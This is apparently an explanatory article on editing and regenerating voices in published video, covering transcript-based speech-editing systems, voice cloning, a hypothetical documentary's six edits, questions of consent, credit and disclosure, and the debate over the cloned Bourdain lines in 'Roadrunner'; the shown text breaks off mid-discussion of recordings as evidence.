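# Editing and Regenerating Voices in Published Video: Consent, Credit and Disclosure

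## What voice editing is and whom it affects

Voice editing means changing recorded speech after the recording session, or producing new speech to go with it. Radio producers, filmmakers and podcasters have long cut hesitations, shortened answers and reduced background noise, but they could not easily add a word that nobody had recorded. With current software, an editor can type a different word into an interview's transcript and hear it in the speaker's voice a moment later. Related tools can read a whole script aloud in a copy of someone's voice, including the voice of a person who has died.

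### Cutting, repairing, replacing and generating

The term covers four operations, which differ in where the words that reach the viewer come from.

Cutting removes or rearranges speech, so everything that remains is something the person said, though perhaps in another order. A cut can still do harm. *Technology edits voices like text* (Emery, 2017) reports a remark by Princeton computer scientist Adam Finkelstein that editors could always change the meaning of a recording just by removing the word "not".

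Repairing a recording changes how it sounds but not the words. An editor might remove traffic noise, or separate the voices of two people who talk over each other.

Replacing words is the newer operation, usually called speech editing. The editor changes the transcript, and the software generates the new words and fits them into the original sound. On screen this can look just like cutting, since the editor alters text in both cases. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech for Text-Based Insertion in Audio Narration* (2021) explains that deleting or moving words only requires the software to line up the text with the sound and join the pieces, while inserting or replacing a word requires it to create speech that the recording does not contain.

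Text-to-speech software turns a script into synthetic speech, which is computer-generated and needs no recording of anyone saying those words. The voice may be a stock synthetic voice, which a service offers ready-made and does not present as any named person, or a voice clone, which imitates a particular real person. A dub, a replacement speech track usually in another language, can use either. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that speech editing is a fundamentally different task from text-to-speech, because an inserted word has to match the real speech on both sides of it.

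These operations describe what happens to the words, and they do not correspond neatly to what software does. SpeechX, a research model from Microsoft, uses a single generative system to remove noise, isolate one speaker from a mixture, replace words and read out text. In one demonstration, it changes the number of teeth in a sentence about a jaw from 182 to 533. Even when SpeechX only removes noise, its output is newly generated sound. Cutting can also involve generated sound. Descript's *Can you hear the edit?*, an account of the technology behind a popular transcript-based editor, describes a function that smooths an abrupt cut by regenerating the words on either side of it. The wording stays the same, but some of the speech around the join is synthetic, so a recording described as "only cut" may still contain generated speech.

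### From tape to transcript

Engineers in Germany developed magnetic tape for sound around 1930, and after the Second World War it spread through radio and music recording. Tape made recordings easy to rearrange. An editor found the right spot by ear, cut the tape with a razor blade and stuck the ends together. Digital editing programs later let editors do the same work on a screen by selecting and pasting pieces of a waveform, a graph of the sound.

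The next step was to let people edit a recording through its transcript. *VoCo* (Jin, Mysore and colleagues, 2017) surveys several such tools. Casares and colleagues built a transcript-based video editor in 2002, and in 2004 Whittaker and Amento let people edit voicemail by copying and pasting its text. In 2012 Berthouzoz and colleagues made a tool for interview video that coloured the transcript to show where a cut would work well, and in 2013 Rubin and colleagues added a way to choose among several takes of a line. These tools saved time, but people could still use only words that someone had recorded, and typing a new word had no effect.

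At its annual MAX conference in November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a system that could change the words in a recording of someone's voice. HuffPost UK's *Adobe's 'Photoshop For Voices' Can Change The Words* recounts how "I kissed my dog and my wife" became "I kissed Jordan three times". VoCo needed about 20 minutes of the person's speech. It searched the existing recording for tiny snippets and stitched them into new words. In the published example, it turned "sixteen" into "seventeen" with pieces of "else", "seventy", "want" and "seen". Many viewers assumed that VoCo used deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most current AI, but Zeyu Jin, the Princeton doctoral student who presented it, told fxguide's *What sorcery is this?* that it did not.

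Press coverage of Adobe's VoCo described whole invented sentences, but Jin and colleagues aimed only to synthesize a word or short phrase. For edits of that length, listeners took the fully automatic versions for untouched recordings more than 60 percent of the time, according to Emery, even though they were listening for edits, which an ordinary audience does not do. The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016) noted that Adobe called VoCo a research project and not yet a product. People raised concerns about misuse in the same week as the demonstration. Eddy Borges Rey, a media lecturer at the University of Stirling, warned in a BBC interview quoted by HuffPost UK that such tools would make it harder for lawyers and journalists to rely on digital media as evidence.

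What VoCo demonstrated ten years ago is now an ordinary function. Descript says its model needs five or six seconds of speech from right beside the edit, whereas VoCo needed 20 minutes. The model also reproduces the background noise and room echo so that the new word does not stand out. Descript's product limits each replacement to English and to 250 characters, or about forty words, but an editor can repeat the action, so the cap does not limit how much of a recording can be synthetic. A companion function adjusts the video to match the new speech, and Descript recommends it for small corrections such as updating a date.

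Adobe's current tools can both repair recorded sound and generate speech. Premiere, its video editor, gained several sound-repair functions in public beta in September 2026. One divides a clip into dialogue, music, ambience and effects, and another splits two overlapping speakers into separate tracks (Subramaniam, 2026, *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations*). Beier (2026), in *Adobe MAX 2026*, tried the beta and found that it worked remarkably well, especially on overlapping speech, but wanted a proper listening test on difficult location sound. Adobe Research (2025) describes a text-to-speech tool with more than 50 voices in 20 languages, and a prototype called Project Clean Take that corrects misspoken dialogue. *Adobe MAX 2025 Sneaks* (RedShark News, 2025) reports that the presenter changed the spoken word "fifth" to "fourth" in the prototype's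 stage demonstration.

Jin, by then a senior scientist at Adobe, also helped develop a tool that translates a video into more than 20 languages and dialects while keeping the speaker's voice. Early versions kept the speaker's accent too, so a Spanish speaker's English sounded Spanish. According to Adobe Research's *The Story of Project Dub Dub Dub* (2025), users objected, and the developers switched to accents that match the chosen language and region. Viewers can still recognise the speaker's voice, but it sounds as it might if the speaker had grown up somewhere else.

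Editing a transcript does not always change the audio. For example, Premiere's command for fixing transcription errors, described in Adobe's *Correct transcript*, changes only the text.

### A documentary with six edits

Suppose a filmmaker is finishing a 12-minute documentary for public release. It includes the filmmaker's own narration, some interviews, a letter by someone who has died, and quotations from written sources. The filmmaker makes six edits.

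| Edit | What the filmmaker does | Where the words come from | What viewers hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Removes noise from an interview | The interviewee | The interviewee, with less noise |
| B | Corrects a phrase in the filmmaker's own narration | The filmmaker | The filmmaker's voice, with one synthetic phrase |
| C | Changes an interviewee's wrong figure, "fifteen", to "fifty" | The interviewee, except for "fifty" | The interviewee's voice, with one synthetic word |
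| D | Adds a reading of the dead person's letter | The dead person | A clone of the dead person's voice |
| E | Adds a Spanish dub | The filmmaker, in translation | A clone of the filmmaker's voice |
| F | Adds readings of the quotations | The people quoted | A stock synthetic voice |

Edit A is a repair. B and C are speech editing, and D, E and F are generation from text.

In B, the old phrase lasts 0.6 seconds and the new one 0.9, so the filmmaker has to shorten a pause by 0.3 seconds or let everything after the phrase move later. Ren and colleagues tested their system on gaps of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, a range that includes phrases of this length. C sounds like an even smaller change because "fifteen" and "fifty" begin alike, but it more than triples the number. If the interviewee is on screen, the lips may also need adjusting.

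The letter in D is genuine and its wording is unchanged, but its writer was never recorded reading it. Filmmakers have generated similar readings before, most famously in a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain.

### Who has a stake

The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the everyday idea of a "speaker" into three roles, several of which one person may fill at once. The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the party whose position they express. *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies these roles to a story that a woman, Ann, tells about something her husband Don said. Ann is the animator because the listeners hear her voice, but Don is the author of the words she repeats, and she holds him to account for them.

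Nobody is confused in the case of Ann and Don, because Ann sounds like Ann. A voice clone removes that cue. In D, the dead person is the author and the voice sounds like theirs, but they never read the letter aloud. In C, the interviewee is the author of the whole sentence except the one word the filmmaker supplied, and listeners can't tell from the voice that it was added. It therefore helps to distinguish the person who actually spoke from the person whose voice the software copies, even when they are the same person.

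The performer and the person whose voice is recreated are sometimes the same person at different times. *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (Squire, 2025) describes a documentary whose participant, Jaime, had transitioned since the period it covers. Jaime recorded the voice-over, and an ElevenLabs tool used old clips to turn it into Jaime's earlier voice while following the inflections of the new reading. The delivery came from a living performer, and only the sound of the voice was synthetic. The filmmaker in D could do the same by having an actor read the letter first.

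The five parties want different things. A speaker doesn't want to be held responsible for words they never said. The author of the words may care about accuracy and credit. This includes the writers quoted in F, whose sentences are read in a voice the writers did not choose. The person whose voice the software copies has an interest in controlling that voice, even when every word is true. Viewers use a recording as evidence of what someone said and how they said it. The publisher, who may be the filmmaker, a broadcaster or a company with a video channel, releases the video and has to answer complaints about it.

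Some people help train a synthetic voice, but listeners would not recognise them in the result, such as the Spanish dub in E. According to Adobe Research, Adobe auditioned 7,000 voices to train its translation model and chose 480 speakers for the first dataset.

### Consent, attribution and disclosure

Arguments about synthetic voices often merge three questions: whether the filmmaker may make the edit, who gets named and paid, and what the publisher tells viewers. The questions are easy to merge because a single line in the closing credits, such as "voice recreated with AI by permission of the family", can report a permission, name a source and inform the audience.

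Documentary makers have begun to treat these questions separately. The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of producers and researchers who find, license and verify archive material, published *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* in 2024. PetaPixel's *Guidelines Aim to Help Documentary Filmmakers Using Generative AI Tools* (2024) lists the guide's four principles as the value of primary sources, transparency, legal considerations and ethical considerations.

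Consent concerns the people whose words or voices an edit uses, and toolmakers can build some consent checks into their products. Descript lets an editor replace someone's words only if the original speaker has created and authorised an AI version of their voice. The underlying model can pick up a voice from a few seconds of adjacent sound, so this rule seems to be the company's choice rather than a technical necessity, and another company could leave it out. Microsoft likewise recommended that any wider use of SpeechX include a procedure to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voice. But someone who permits the use of their voice has not necessarily approved each sentence made with it. The interviewee in C could authorise a clone and not know about the later "fifty" edit.

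Attribution covers who is credited and who is paid. The people who might be credited for the letter in D include its writer, whose voice the clone imitates, and any actor whose reading guided the software. Some of them, or an estate, might be paid regardless of who is credited.

Disclosure, if it is owed at all, is owed to the audience, and settling consent and credit does not settle whether it is owed. In B, the filmmaker needs no one else's permission to alter their own voice, but viewers may or may not want to know about the change. In F, no identifiable person's voice is at issue, but a viewer could mistake the reader for a human narrator. In C, the interviewee might gladly approve the correction, but the audience would still believe that the interviewee said "fifty" in the interview. A caption at that moment would correct that belief, whether or not anyone had asked the interviewee.

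## How software replaces words in a recording

Suppose the narration in edit B says "last May", but the event took place in August. After the filmmaker types "last August" into the transcript, the software has to find the old phrase in the audio, work out how long the new one should last, generate it and join it to the words on either side.

### Finding the phrase

The software first needs a transcript, and speech recognisers make mistakes. Whisper, a common recogniser, got roughly one word in nineteen wrong on the unedited test clips that Peng, Huang and colleagues used in *VOICECRAFT* (2024). The filmmaker should correct errors near the edit before replacing any words, because the software uses the transcript to locate words in the recording.

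A second program then performs forced alignment, using the words and the sound together to estimate when each word starts and ends. *CosyEdit* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps in the traditional procedure. The software compares the old and new transcripts to find the words that differ, looks up their times, cuts out that stretch and generates a replacement. In "say again, then say again", an aligner that receives only the word "again" can't tell which one the editor means, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *dots.tts.edit*, mark the chosen occurrence inside the full sentence.

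The times are only estimates, and words in continuous speech run into each other. Many people barely pronounce the "t" in "last May", but in "last August" it runs audibly into the vowel. If the software replaced only "May" with "August", "last" would keep the wrong pronunciation. Editing systems therefore also regenerate some of the speech around the changed words. Peng and colleagues add a margin of 0.05 to 0.14 seconds on each side. Wang and colleagues add 0.4 seconds when constructing training examples.

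With the wider margin, edit B replaces 1.4 seconds of narration with 1.7 seconds of generated sound. Only 0.9 seconds of that is the new phrase, and the other 0.8 seconds repeats speech the filmmaker had already recorded.

### Estimating how long the new words will last

There is no recording of the new phrase to measure, so the software has to estimate its length from the speaker's usual pace. Wang and colleagues divide the length of the original text by the length of the recording, which gives a speaking rate, and then divide the length of the new text by that rate. Shoham, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Multi Codec Discrete Diffusion Model for Text Guided Speech Inpainting and Editing*, describe a version that counts phonemes, the individual sounds of speech:

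new duration = phonemes in the new phrase ÷ phonemes the speaker produces per second

"Last May" has six phonemes and "last August" has nine. If the filmmaker narrates at ten phonemes a second, the two phrases in edit B last 0.6 and 0.9 seconds, a difference of 0.3 seconds.

This rule treats all phonemes as equally long, but the vowel in "May" can stretch a good deal, while the second vowel in "August" is very short. Shoham and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict the duration from the phonemes, the speaker's rate and the phrase's position in the sentence. They measured the benefit by having a speech recogniser transcribe the edited clips and calculating the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words that should be there. The learned estimate lowered the rate from 13.6 to 12.1 percent.

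A poor estimate is audible because the generator rushes the words or drops part of them when the gap is too short, and drags them out when it is too long. Ren and colleagues suspect that such a mismatch explains the 12 percent error rate of FluentSpeech, an older system, when it inserted words.

Other systems don't fix the length beforehand. They generate sound piece by piece until they produce a signal to stop, so the length can vary with the phrase. But the signal may come late. Ren and colleagues found that VoiceCraft, built by Peng and colleagues, often kept generating sound for too long when the task was to delete words, and its error rate on that task was 17 percent.

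### Sound as a sequence of codes

Digital audio is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 or more for each second of speech. Generating such a list directly is difficult, so many editing systems first compress it with a neural codec, a pair of networks that turn sound into a short sequence of whole numbers, called codec tokens, and back again.

VoiceCraft uses the codec EnCodec, which divides sound into steps of a fiftieth of a second and describes each step with four tokens, so a second of speech becomes 200 tokens. Each token selects one of 2,048 entries in a learned table, or codebook. The first token gives a rough approximation of the sound, the second encodes what the first missed, and the remaining two refine the result. The old phrase in edit B occupies 30 steps, or 120 tokens, and the new one needs 45 steps, or 180 tokens.

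Once speech is a sequence of tokens, replacing a phrase resembles filling in a blank in a text, and engineers call it infilling. To train a model for it, they take ordinary recordings, hide a stretch of tokens and have the model predict them from the transcript and the tokens on both sides. This doesn't require pairs of recordings that differ by one phrase, which hardly exist. When the filmmaker makes edit B, the model does the same task, but the transcript now contains "last August", so the most probable tokens for the gap are those of "last August" in the filmmaker's voice, at the filmmaker's pace and with the same room acoustics.

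### VoiceCraft

Models that generate a sequence from left to right have difficulty with infilling because they can use what came before the gap but not what comes after, and a new phrase has to lead smoothly into the next word. Peng and colleagues solved this by reordering the tokens. If steps 2 to 4 of a six-step recording are to be replaced, VoiceCraft puts a marker in their place and moves the gap to the end, so the order becomes 1, marker, 5, 6, marker, 2, 3, 4. By the time the model reaches the missing steps, it has already processed everything on both sides of them. VoiceCraft also delays each codebook by one step relative to the one before, so that the model can base the finer tokens for any moment on the coarser ones.

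Generation is partly random, and some attempts come out badly. Peng and colleagues noticed overlong silences and dragged-out sounds when the model kept repeating a token. As a crude but automatic fix, they generated ten versions of each edit, discarded the four longest and picked one of the other six at random.

RealEdit, a dataset made to test VoiceCraft, contains 310 clips of 5 to 12 seconds from audiobooks, YouTube videos and podcasts. Native English speakers edited the transcripts, changing from one to sixteen words while keeping each sentence grammatical and meaningful. Then 64 people recruited online compared the edited clips with the original recordings and chose which sounded more natural, with five people judging each pair. They preferred the edited clip 40.3 percent of the time and the original 43.6 percent, and called the rest a tie.

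That was a strong result for 2024, but it measures only naturalness. A listener who finds two clips equally natural might still notice an edit when asked to look for one. RealEdit also provides limited evidence about small corrections, because only 38 of its 310 clips replace one or two words in a single place, as edits B and C do. For all single edits of one or two words, listeners were almost evenly split, 39.7 percent to 41.0 percent. When a clip had two separate edits, listeners favored the original, 47 percent to 40 percent.

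### What the 2026 systems changed

Researchers have since attacked different weak points of this procedure, and their systems differ in how much of the original recording survives.

CosyEdit works without a separate aligner. Chen and colleagues started from CosyVoice, an existing text-to-speech model, and trained it further on 250 hours of paired examples. To make each pair, they cut a stretch out of a real recording, split it in two and put back a different half each time, so the two clips differ only at that spot. The model takes the original speech and the new text and produces the whole edited sentence, reusing the old tokens where the text hasn't changed. On RealEdit its word error rate was 4.5 percent, against 6.6 for VoiceCraft. Ten listeners who rated 40 of the edits gave CosyEdit 4.15 out of 5 for the edit itself and 4.04 for how well it matched and preserved the original, while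 VoiceCraft got 4.04 and 4.08. CosyEdit made fewer word errors, but this small listening test gives no sign that it preserves the surrounding speech any better.

A codec token mixes what someone says with how the voice and the room sound, so a model that changes the words can also alter those sounds. Ren and colleagues' system instead edits semantic tokens, which carry the words and a rough outline of the rhythm. A separate decoder, which stays fixed during training, then rebuilds the voice and acoustics.

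After the usual training, the system undergoes reinforcement learning, in which it generates eight candidates for each gap and learns from the ones that score best. A text-to-speech model rates how probable each candidate is as natural speech (the "self-consistency" reward), and a recogniser checks the words. The probability score alone would be easy to game, since silence or repetition can be highly probable. A candidate therefore scores zero if its word error rate exceeds 20 percent or its length differs from the reference by more than 20 percent. In the formula, the text-to-speech rating takes into account the text and the speech before the gap but not the speech after it, so the reward bears more directly on how an edit begins than on how it rejoins the sentence.

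When replacing words, the system had an error rate of 4.1 percent on the basic set of a public benchmark, compared with 12.0 percent for VoiceCraft. Fifteen raters gave it 3.96 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.57 for VoiceCraft. Most of the improvement came from the change of tokens, since the error rate was already 4.4 percent and the naturalness score 3.88 before the reinforcement learning. Longer gaps remained harder to fill, and a computed measure of similarity to the speaker's voice fell from 0.865 to 0.811 when the gap grew from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

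SIEDD, the system by Shoham and colleagues, also generates codec tokens, but not from left to right. It uses discrete diffusion. The whole gap starts out blank, and the model fills in and refines tokens anywhere in it over many passes, using the speech on both sides as context. It completes the coarsest codebook first, then uses it to generate the next. Filling all four codebooks at once raised the same model's error rate from 12.1 to 15.2 percent.

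SIEDD made slightly fewer word errors than VoiceCraft, 12.1 percent against 12.4, when both used the same codec and training data. It also matched the sound better, scoring about 31 percent lower on a standard measure of spectral difference. Shoham and colleagues suggest that left-to-right systems do worse with several gaps because early errors carry over into later gaps. Their figures support this for SSR-Speech, which is, like VoiceCraft, a left-to-right editor. Its error rate rose from 12.6 percent with one quarter-second gap to 29.8 percent with three one-second gaps, while VoiceCraft's rose only from 12.6 to 14.6 percent.

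Peng and colleagues report a word error rate of 6.1 percent for VoiceCraft on RealEdit. For the same model, Chen and colleagues report 6.6 percent, and Shoham and colleagues report 12.4 percent, having left out the podcast clips because they are no longer available. Differences of this size between test set-ups are larger than most of the claimed improvements, so systems can be ranked meaningfully only by results from the same paper.

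Wang and colleagues, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, use both the old approach and the new one. To make training examples for their model, dots.tts.edit, they cut and fill. The software generates the changed phrase and its margins, copies the rest of the waveform unchanged and blends the joins over 20 milliseconds. The finished model takes in the original recording and generates the complete sentence again, without copying any of the waveform. It has learned from the examples to change only what the editor marked. The editor's marks can also set the pitch, speed or emotion of a phrase, or the length of a pause.

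Their test set, doteBench, allows a direct comparison of the two approaches:

| Result on doteBench | Cut and fill | dots.tts.edit |
|---|---|---|
| Word errors at the edit, small changes | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Word errors at the edit, long or multiple changes | 24.9% | 14.5% |
| Pitch drift in words that should stay the same, small changes | 1.0 semitone | 2.1 semitones |
| Similarity to the original voice, small changes | 0.918 | 0.852 |

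For long or multiple changes, regenerating the sentence gets more words right. For a correction as small as B or C, cutting and filling was slightly more accurate and left the other words closer to how the speaker said them. It also leaves most of the recording unchanged, which makes it easier for a filmmaker to say exactly what is synthetic. An editor with a system that regenerates everything can recover part of this advantage by pasting the original sound back around the new phrase. When Chen and colleagues tried this with CosyEdit, voice similarity improved, but the word error rate rose from 4.5 to 5.8 percent.

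Other recent models aim to simplify the request. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) describes a model that takes an instruction in ordinary language and finds the words to change, and *AuK Technical Report* (2026) presents an open-source model that edits both speech and singing. Both had error rates of about 25 percent on doteBench's small changes, but a competitor designed that test. *SpeechEditBench* (2026), an independent test, shows a much smaller gap between AuK and dots.tts.edit, which successfully completed 92 and 94 percent of word edits, respectively. OpenAI's commercial voice model GPT-Realtime completed 97 percent.

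### Making up 0.3 seconds

None of these systems deals with what happens to the rest of the film. If the filmmaker lets all later sound shift back by 0.3 seconds and leaves the picture alone, each interviewee who appears afterwards will be heard seven and a half frames after their lips move, at 25 frames a second. The tolerance for lip movements is about one frame, according to *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing* (2026), a survey of the field. A second such correction would double the error.

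The filmmaker has several ways to absorb the difference before it reaches an interview.

| Method | What it takes | What the audience may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the next pause | A pause comfortably longer than 0.3 seconds | A narrator who seems to hurry on |
| Speed up the new phrase | 0.9 seconds of speech in 0.6, or 1.5 times the normal speed | One rushed phrase |
| Speed up the whole passage | About 3 percent over nine seconds | Probably nothing |
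| Hold a shot longer | Eight extra frames, plus 0.02 seconds of silence | A slightly later cut |

Shortening a pause is usually the easiest fix, since narration has plenty of pauses and no more speech has to be synthesized. It changes the timing of the delivery, which matters little when filmmakers edit their own voices but can matter in an interview, where a pause before an answer may be meaningful.

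If the speaker is on screen, the video needs editing too. Flynn, Paier and colleagues (2026) point out in *EditYourself* that ordinary video editors leave a visible jump when someone inserts or removes speech. Common lip-sync tools keep the original number of frames, so they can't make room for a longer phrase. Flynn and colleagues built a model that adds, removes or retimes frames to follow the transcript. In *FacEDiT*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025) edit facial movement much as speech editors edit sound. Their software blanks the movement in the edited section, stretches or shrinks the gap to fit the new speech, and fills it using the new audio and the surrounding movement. It then resamples the video frames to match.

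### How edits go wrong

Average scores hide the faults that an editor has to listen for. The most common is probably misplaced stress. A model can produce the right word in the right voice but put the emphasis where the speaker wouldn't, so that the sentence sounds like an answer to a different question. *SpeechEditBench* tests changing words and changing the stress on a word as separate tasks, and a model that succeeds at the first may still fail at the second.

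In edit C, stress also affects the meaning. "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in which syllable is stronger and in the final "n". Chen and colleagues found that, partway through CosyEdit's training, the recogniser began to transcribe more words as similar-sounding ones. They attributed this to unnatural phoneme lengths, a side effect of making the model follow the rhythm of the original speech. A "fifty" with the rhythm of the old "fifteen" could easily sound like "fifteen" again. The best check is to play the clip to someone who doesn't know which number to expect. The software can also misread numbers typed as digits, for example by reading a year as a quantity, so it's safer to write them out as words.

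The software sometimes leaves the old words in place. CosyEdit tended to do this when Chen and colleagues gave it only the new text. When they also gave it the old transcript, the error rate fell from 6.4 to 4.5 percent.

Replacing a word can change the room sound, so that the traffic stops for one word or the speaker seems to step into a studio. Text-to-speech models learn largely from clean recordings and tend to produce clean speech. Before its retraining, CosyVoice scored 3.95 on an automatic measure of sound quality, while the real recordings scored 3.34. That higher score is a fault in a speech edit, because the new word has to be as noisy as the words around it. Sampling rate can cause a similar problem. VoiceCraft, SIEDD and CosyEdit work at 16,000 samples a second, which can't carry any sound above 8,000 hertz. Video normally uses 48,000 samples a second, so a word from one of these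 systems may seem muffled next to the original. The dots.tts.edit model works at 48,000.

Bad joins come from misplaced cuts. If the aligner puts a boundary inside a word, the listener may hear half a consonant, a doubled one, or two words slurred together. Moving the edges of the edit to a pause often fixes this, but it makes more of the sentence synthetic. Systems that regenerate the whole sentence have fewer joins, but they can change words outside the intended edit, and an editor who checks only the new phrase will miss those changes.

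Mismatched lips are most obvious on sounds that close the mouth. If the filmmaker had spoken the narration to camera, the lips would meet for the "m" of "May" while the soundtrack had the open vowel of "August". "Fifteen" and "fifty" look nearly the same until the end, so the interviewee in C may need little more than a timing adjustment. Regenerating the face can also introduce faults. According to Flynn and colleagues, models that work from a single photograph often invent teeth, wrinkles or gestures, which people notice particularly in videos of themselves.

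### How much of a voice the software needs

For a small correction, the software copies the voice from the recording around the gap. A clone that reads new text, as in edits D and E, needs a separate sample, but a few seconds are now enough. Peng and colleagues gave VoiceCraft about three seconds of each speaker, with a transcript. Listeners rated the cloned voice's similarity to the speaker's at 4.34 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for a real recording of the same person. Naturalness was harder to achieve with everyday sound. On clips from YouTube, listeners rated the naturalness of VoiceCraft's speech at 4.18 and that of the real recordings at 4.64.

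A short sample captures how a person spoke at only one moment. *A Unified Neural Codec Language Model for Selective Editable Text to Speech Generation* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that models of this type imitate everything in the sample together, including the speaker's voice, rhythm and mood. When Wang and colleagues made training examples with different emotions, they switched to neutral samples because expressive ones carried their emotion into the new speech. For the letter in D, the filmmaker may have only a few old recordings to choose from. If the clearest one is a cheerful wedding toast, the clone is liable to read the letter cheerfully, whatever the letter is about.

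## Judging whether an edit misleads viewers

Morgan Neville's 2021 documentary about Anthony Bourdain, *Roadrunner*, did much the same as the filmmaker plans in edit D. It uses a clone of Bourdain's voice to read sentences he wrote but never recorded, and Neville meant viewers not to notice. When he admitted this, people argued over it, raising most of the arguments still used about whether a voice edit deceives its audience.

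### Three lines in *Roadrunner*

Bourdain died by suicide in 2018 and left behind an enormous amount of recorded speech. According to Neville's account in Pearson (2021), *‘Roadrunner’ Features Some Anthony Bourdain Voiceovers Created Using Artificial Intelligence*, the production team collected Bourdain's voice-over sessions, audiobooks, podcasts and radio interviews, and sorted the best lines by theme into a 500-page spreadsheet. But Bourdain had never spoken some of the sentences Neville wanted, so the team spent months building an AI model of his voice. The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I. model of his voice'* reports Neville's remark that more than ten hours of Bourdain's speech went into the model.

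The model generated three lines in the finished film. Los Angeles Times' *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain’s voice are only a taste* (2021) puts them at 45 seconds of narration. Neville has identified only one of them, which comes from an email to the artist David Choe, a friend of Bourdain's. Good Morning America's *'Roadrunner' director defends use of AI technology in Anthony Bourdain documentary* quotes it as "You are successful, and I am successful, and I'm wondering: Are you happy?" Lydia Tenaglia, a consulting producer on the film, told MovieMaker that Choe begins to read the email aloud, and then Bourdain's voice takes over.

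The content of that line, not its sound, gave the technique away. The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead* recounts that Helen Rosner of The New Yorker asked Neville how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email. A sentence from one of Bourdain's books might not have raised that question, since Bourdain had recorded audiobooks. Neville told Rosner that viewers wouldn't know which the other lines were, and joked, "We can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later." Rosner's article appeared in July 2021, the day before the film opened and after most critics had filed their reviews. Pearson, whose interview came out the same day, had not noticed anything either.

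Neville told Pearson in his defence that "we weren't putting words in his mouth" and that the lines only articulated things Bourdain had already said. Bourdain had written them rather than said them, which is why the production needed a model to voice them. Limbong's *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?* quotes a later statement in which Neville said that the estate and the literary agent had given their blessing. Neville also said that Bourdain's widow had thought Bourdain would have been "cool with that". Ottavia Bourdain, apparently the person Neville meant, disputed this account of consent, replying on Twitter that she "certainly was NOT the one" who had said so.

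Reactions were divided, and the positions have hardly changed since. The Forward's critic had half suspected a reconstruction and still felt duped. In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *‘Roadrunner’ uses AI for Bourdain soundalike*, Steve James, the director of *Hoop Dreams*, who had not yet seen the film, called the choice "troublesome and scary" and asked why the friend couldn't simply have gone on reading. Tenaglia, who had worked with Bourdain since 2000, thought Bourdain would have had a big laugh. The Daily Beast's *Director Defends Resurrecting Anthony Bourdain With AI* reports that in 2026 Neville still described the lines as a tribute to Bourdain's irreverence, "like an Easter egg". He also said he had not used the technique since and would hesitate to use it again.

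Whether the film misled anyone depends on what viewers came to believe and which of those beliefs a filmmaker is responsible for. What Bourdain would probably have thought matters to his friends, but it doesn't determine whether viewers were misled.

### Only a false message deceives

Tenaglia's argument starts from how people make documentaries. Filmmakers stage re-creations, add sound and alter archive footage, and even placing two images side by side steers what viewers think. On this production view, a cloned voice is "just another tool in the toolbox", and an edit deceives only if it leaves viewers with a false message. By that test, the email scene did not deceive viewers, because Bourdain did ask a friend that question.

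Broadcasting practice gives the production view considerable support. WNYC Studios' *Pulling Back the Curtain* describes how NPR, the US public radio network, edited interviews that many listeners took to be live or complete. On the raw tape of one interview, the journalist David Carr says "you" five times in a single sentence. The presenters of the comedy show *Car Talk* sometimes had extra laughs added from a file. Most of this editing was cutting, but the added laughs were sounds that nobody made on that occasion, and few people would call them a fraud.

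British regulators also judge the result rather than the tool. Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, written for the press regulator IPSO, explains that IPSO's code covers all published content, whatever tools the publisher used. Antoniou's *Ofcom guidance to broadcasters on synthetic media* (2023) explains that Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, took the same position on synthetic media and considered its existing Broadcasting Code adequate.

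The production view also keeps attention on larger distortions. *Bourdain's Wake*, in The Nation, criticized the cloned voice in *Roadrunner* but saw a larger problem in the film's selective use of evidence. The film left out Asia Argento, with whom Bourdain had been romantically involved. A documentary with only genuine voices can mislead people far more by omission than *Roadrunner* did with three cloned lines.

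It is hard to decide whether a speaker's delivery counts as part of the message. Jason Sheehan, who had reviewed the film for NPR, told Limbong that the technique might not be so different from having the actor Sam Waterston read Abraham Lincoln's letters in Ken Burns's series about the American Civil War. But viewers of that series know they are hearing an actor, whereas viewers of *Roadrunner* thought they were hearing Bourdain. The email scene led them to believe that he had asked the question, which was true, and that he had sounded a particular way when he asked it, which was false. "Are you happy?" can be tender, needling or desperate, and the tone isn't clear from the email. Viewers are bound to listen for the difference because the film is about a man who killed himself.

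Reading a living person's email in a clone of their voice would raise the same question of honesty as the Bourdain case. An essay from the Prindle Institute separates that question from unease about death and points out that people imitate the dead all the time. The production view is right that the tool itself doesn't matter, but an edit can also mislead viewers about who spoke and how.

### A recording is evidence that someone spoke

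Viewers ordinarily take a recorded voice as evidence that this person said these words on that occasion. If so, a generated sentence misleads them even when its content is true, because nobody said it.

The philosopher Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues for the stronger claim that recordings are better than testimony because they work more like seeing and hearing for oneself. Testimony, in philosophy, is knowledge that people get from somebody's say-so, and it is only as good as the speaker's honesty and competence. One of Rini's examples is a nineteenth-century painting of a Greek temple in Sicily. Rini had been there and felt that something in the picture was off. A photograph showed that the painter had arranged the temple and the city in a way that no real viewpoint allows. A photograph can also show things that the photographer never noticed, and Cardiff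 University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* makes this point about video in explaining Rini's argument.

People can use recordings to check what others say, because recordings don't rest on anyone's word. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known in advance about the Watergate cover-up, and then a tape showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Rini calls this checking role an "epistemic backstop". It usually works without anyone playing a tape, because people speak more carefully about public events that somebody might have recorded.

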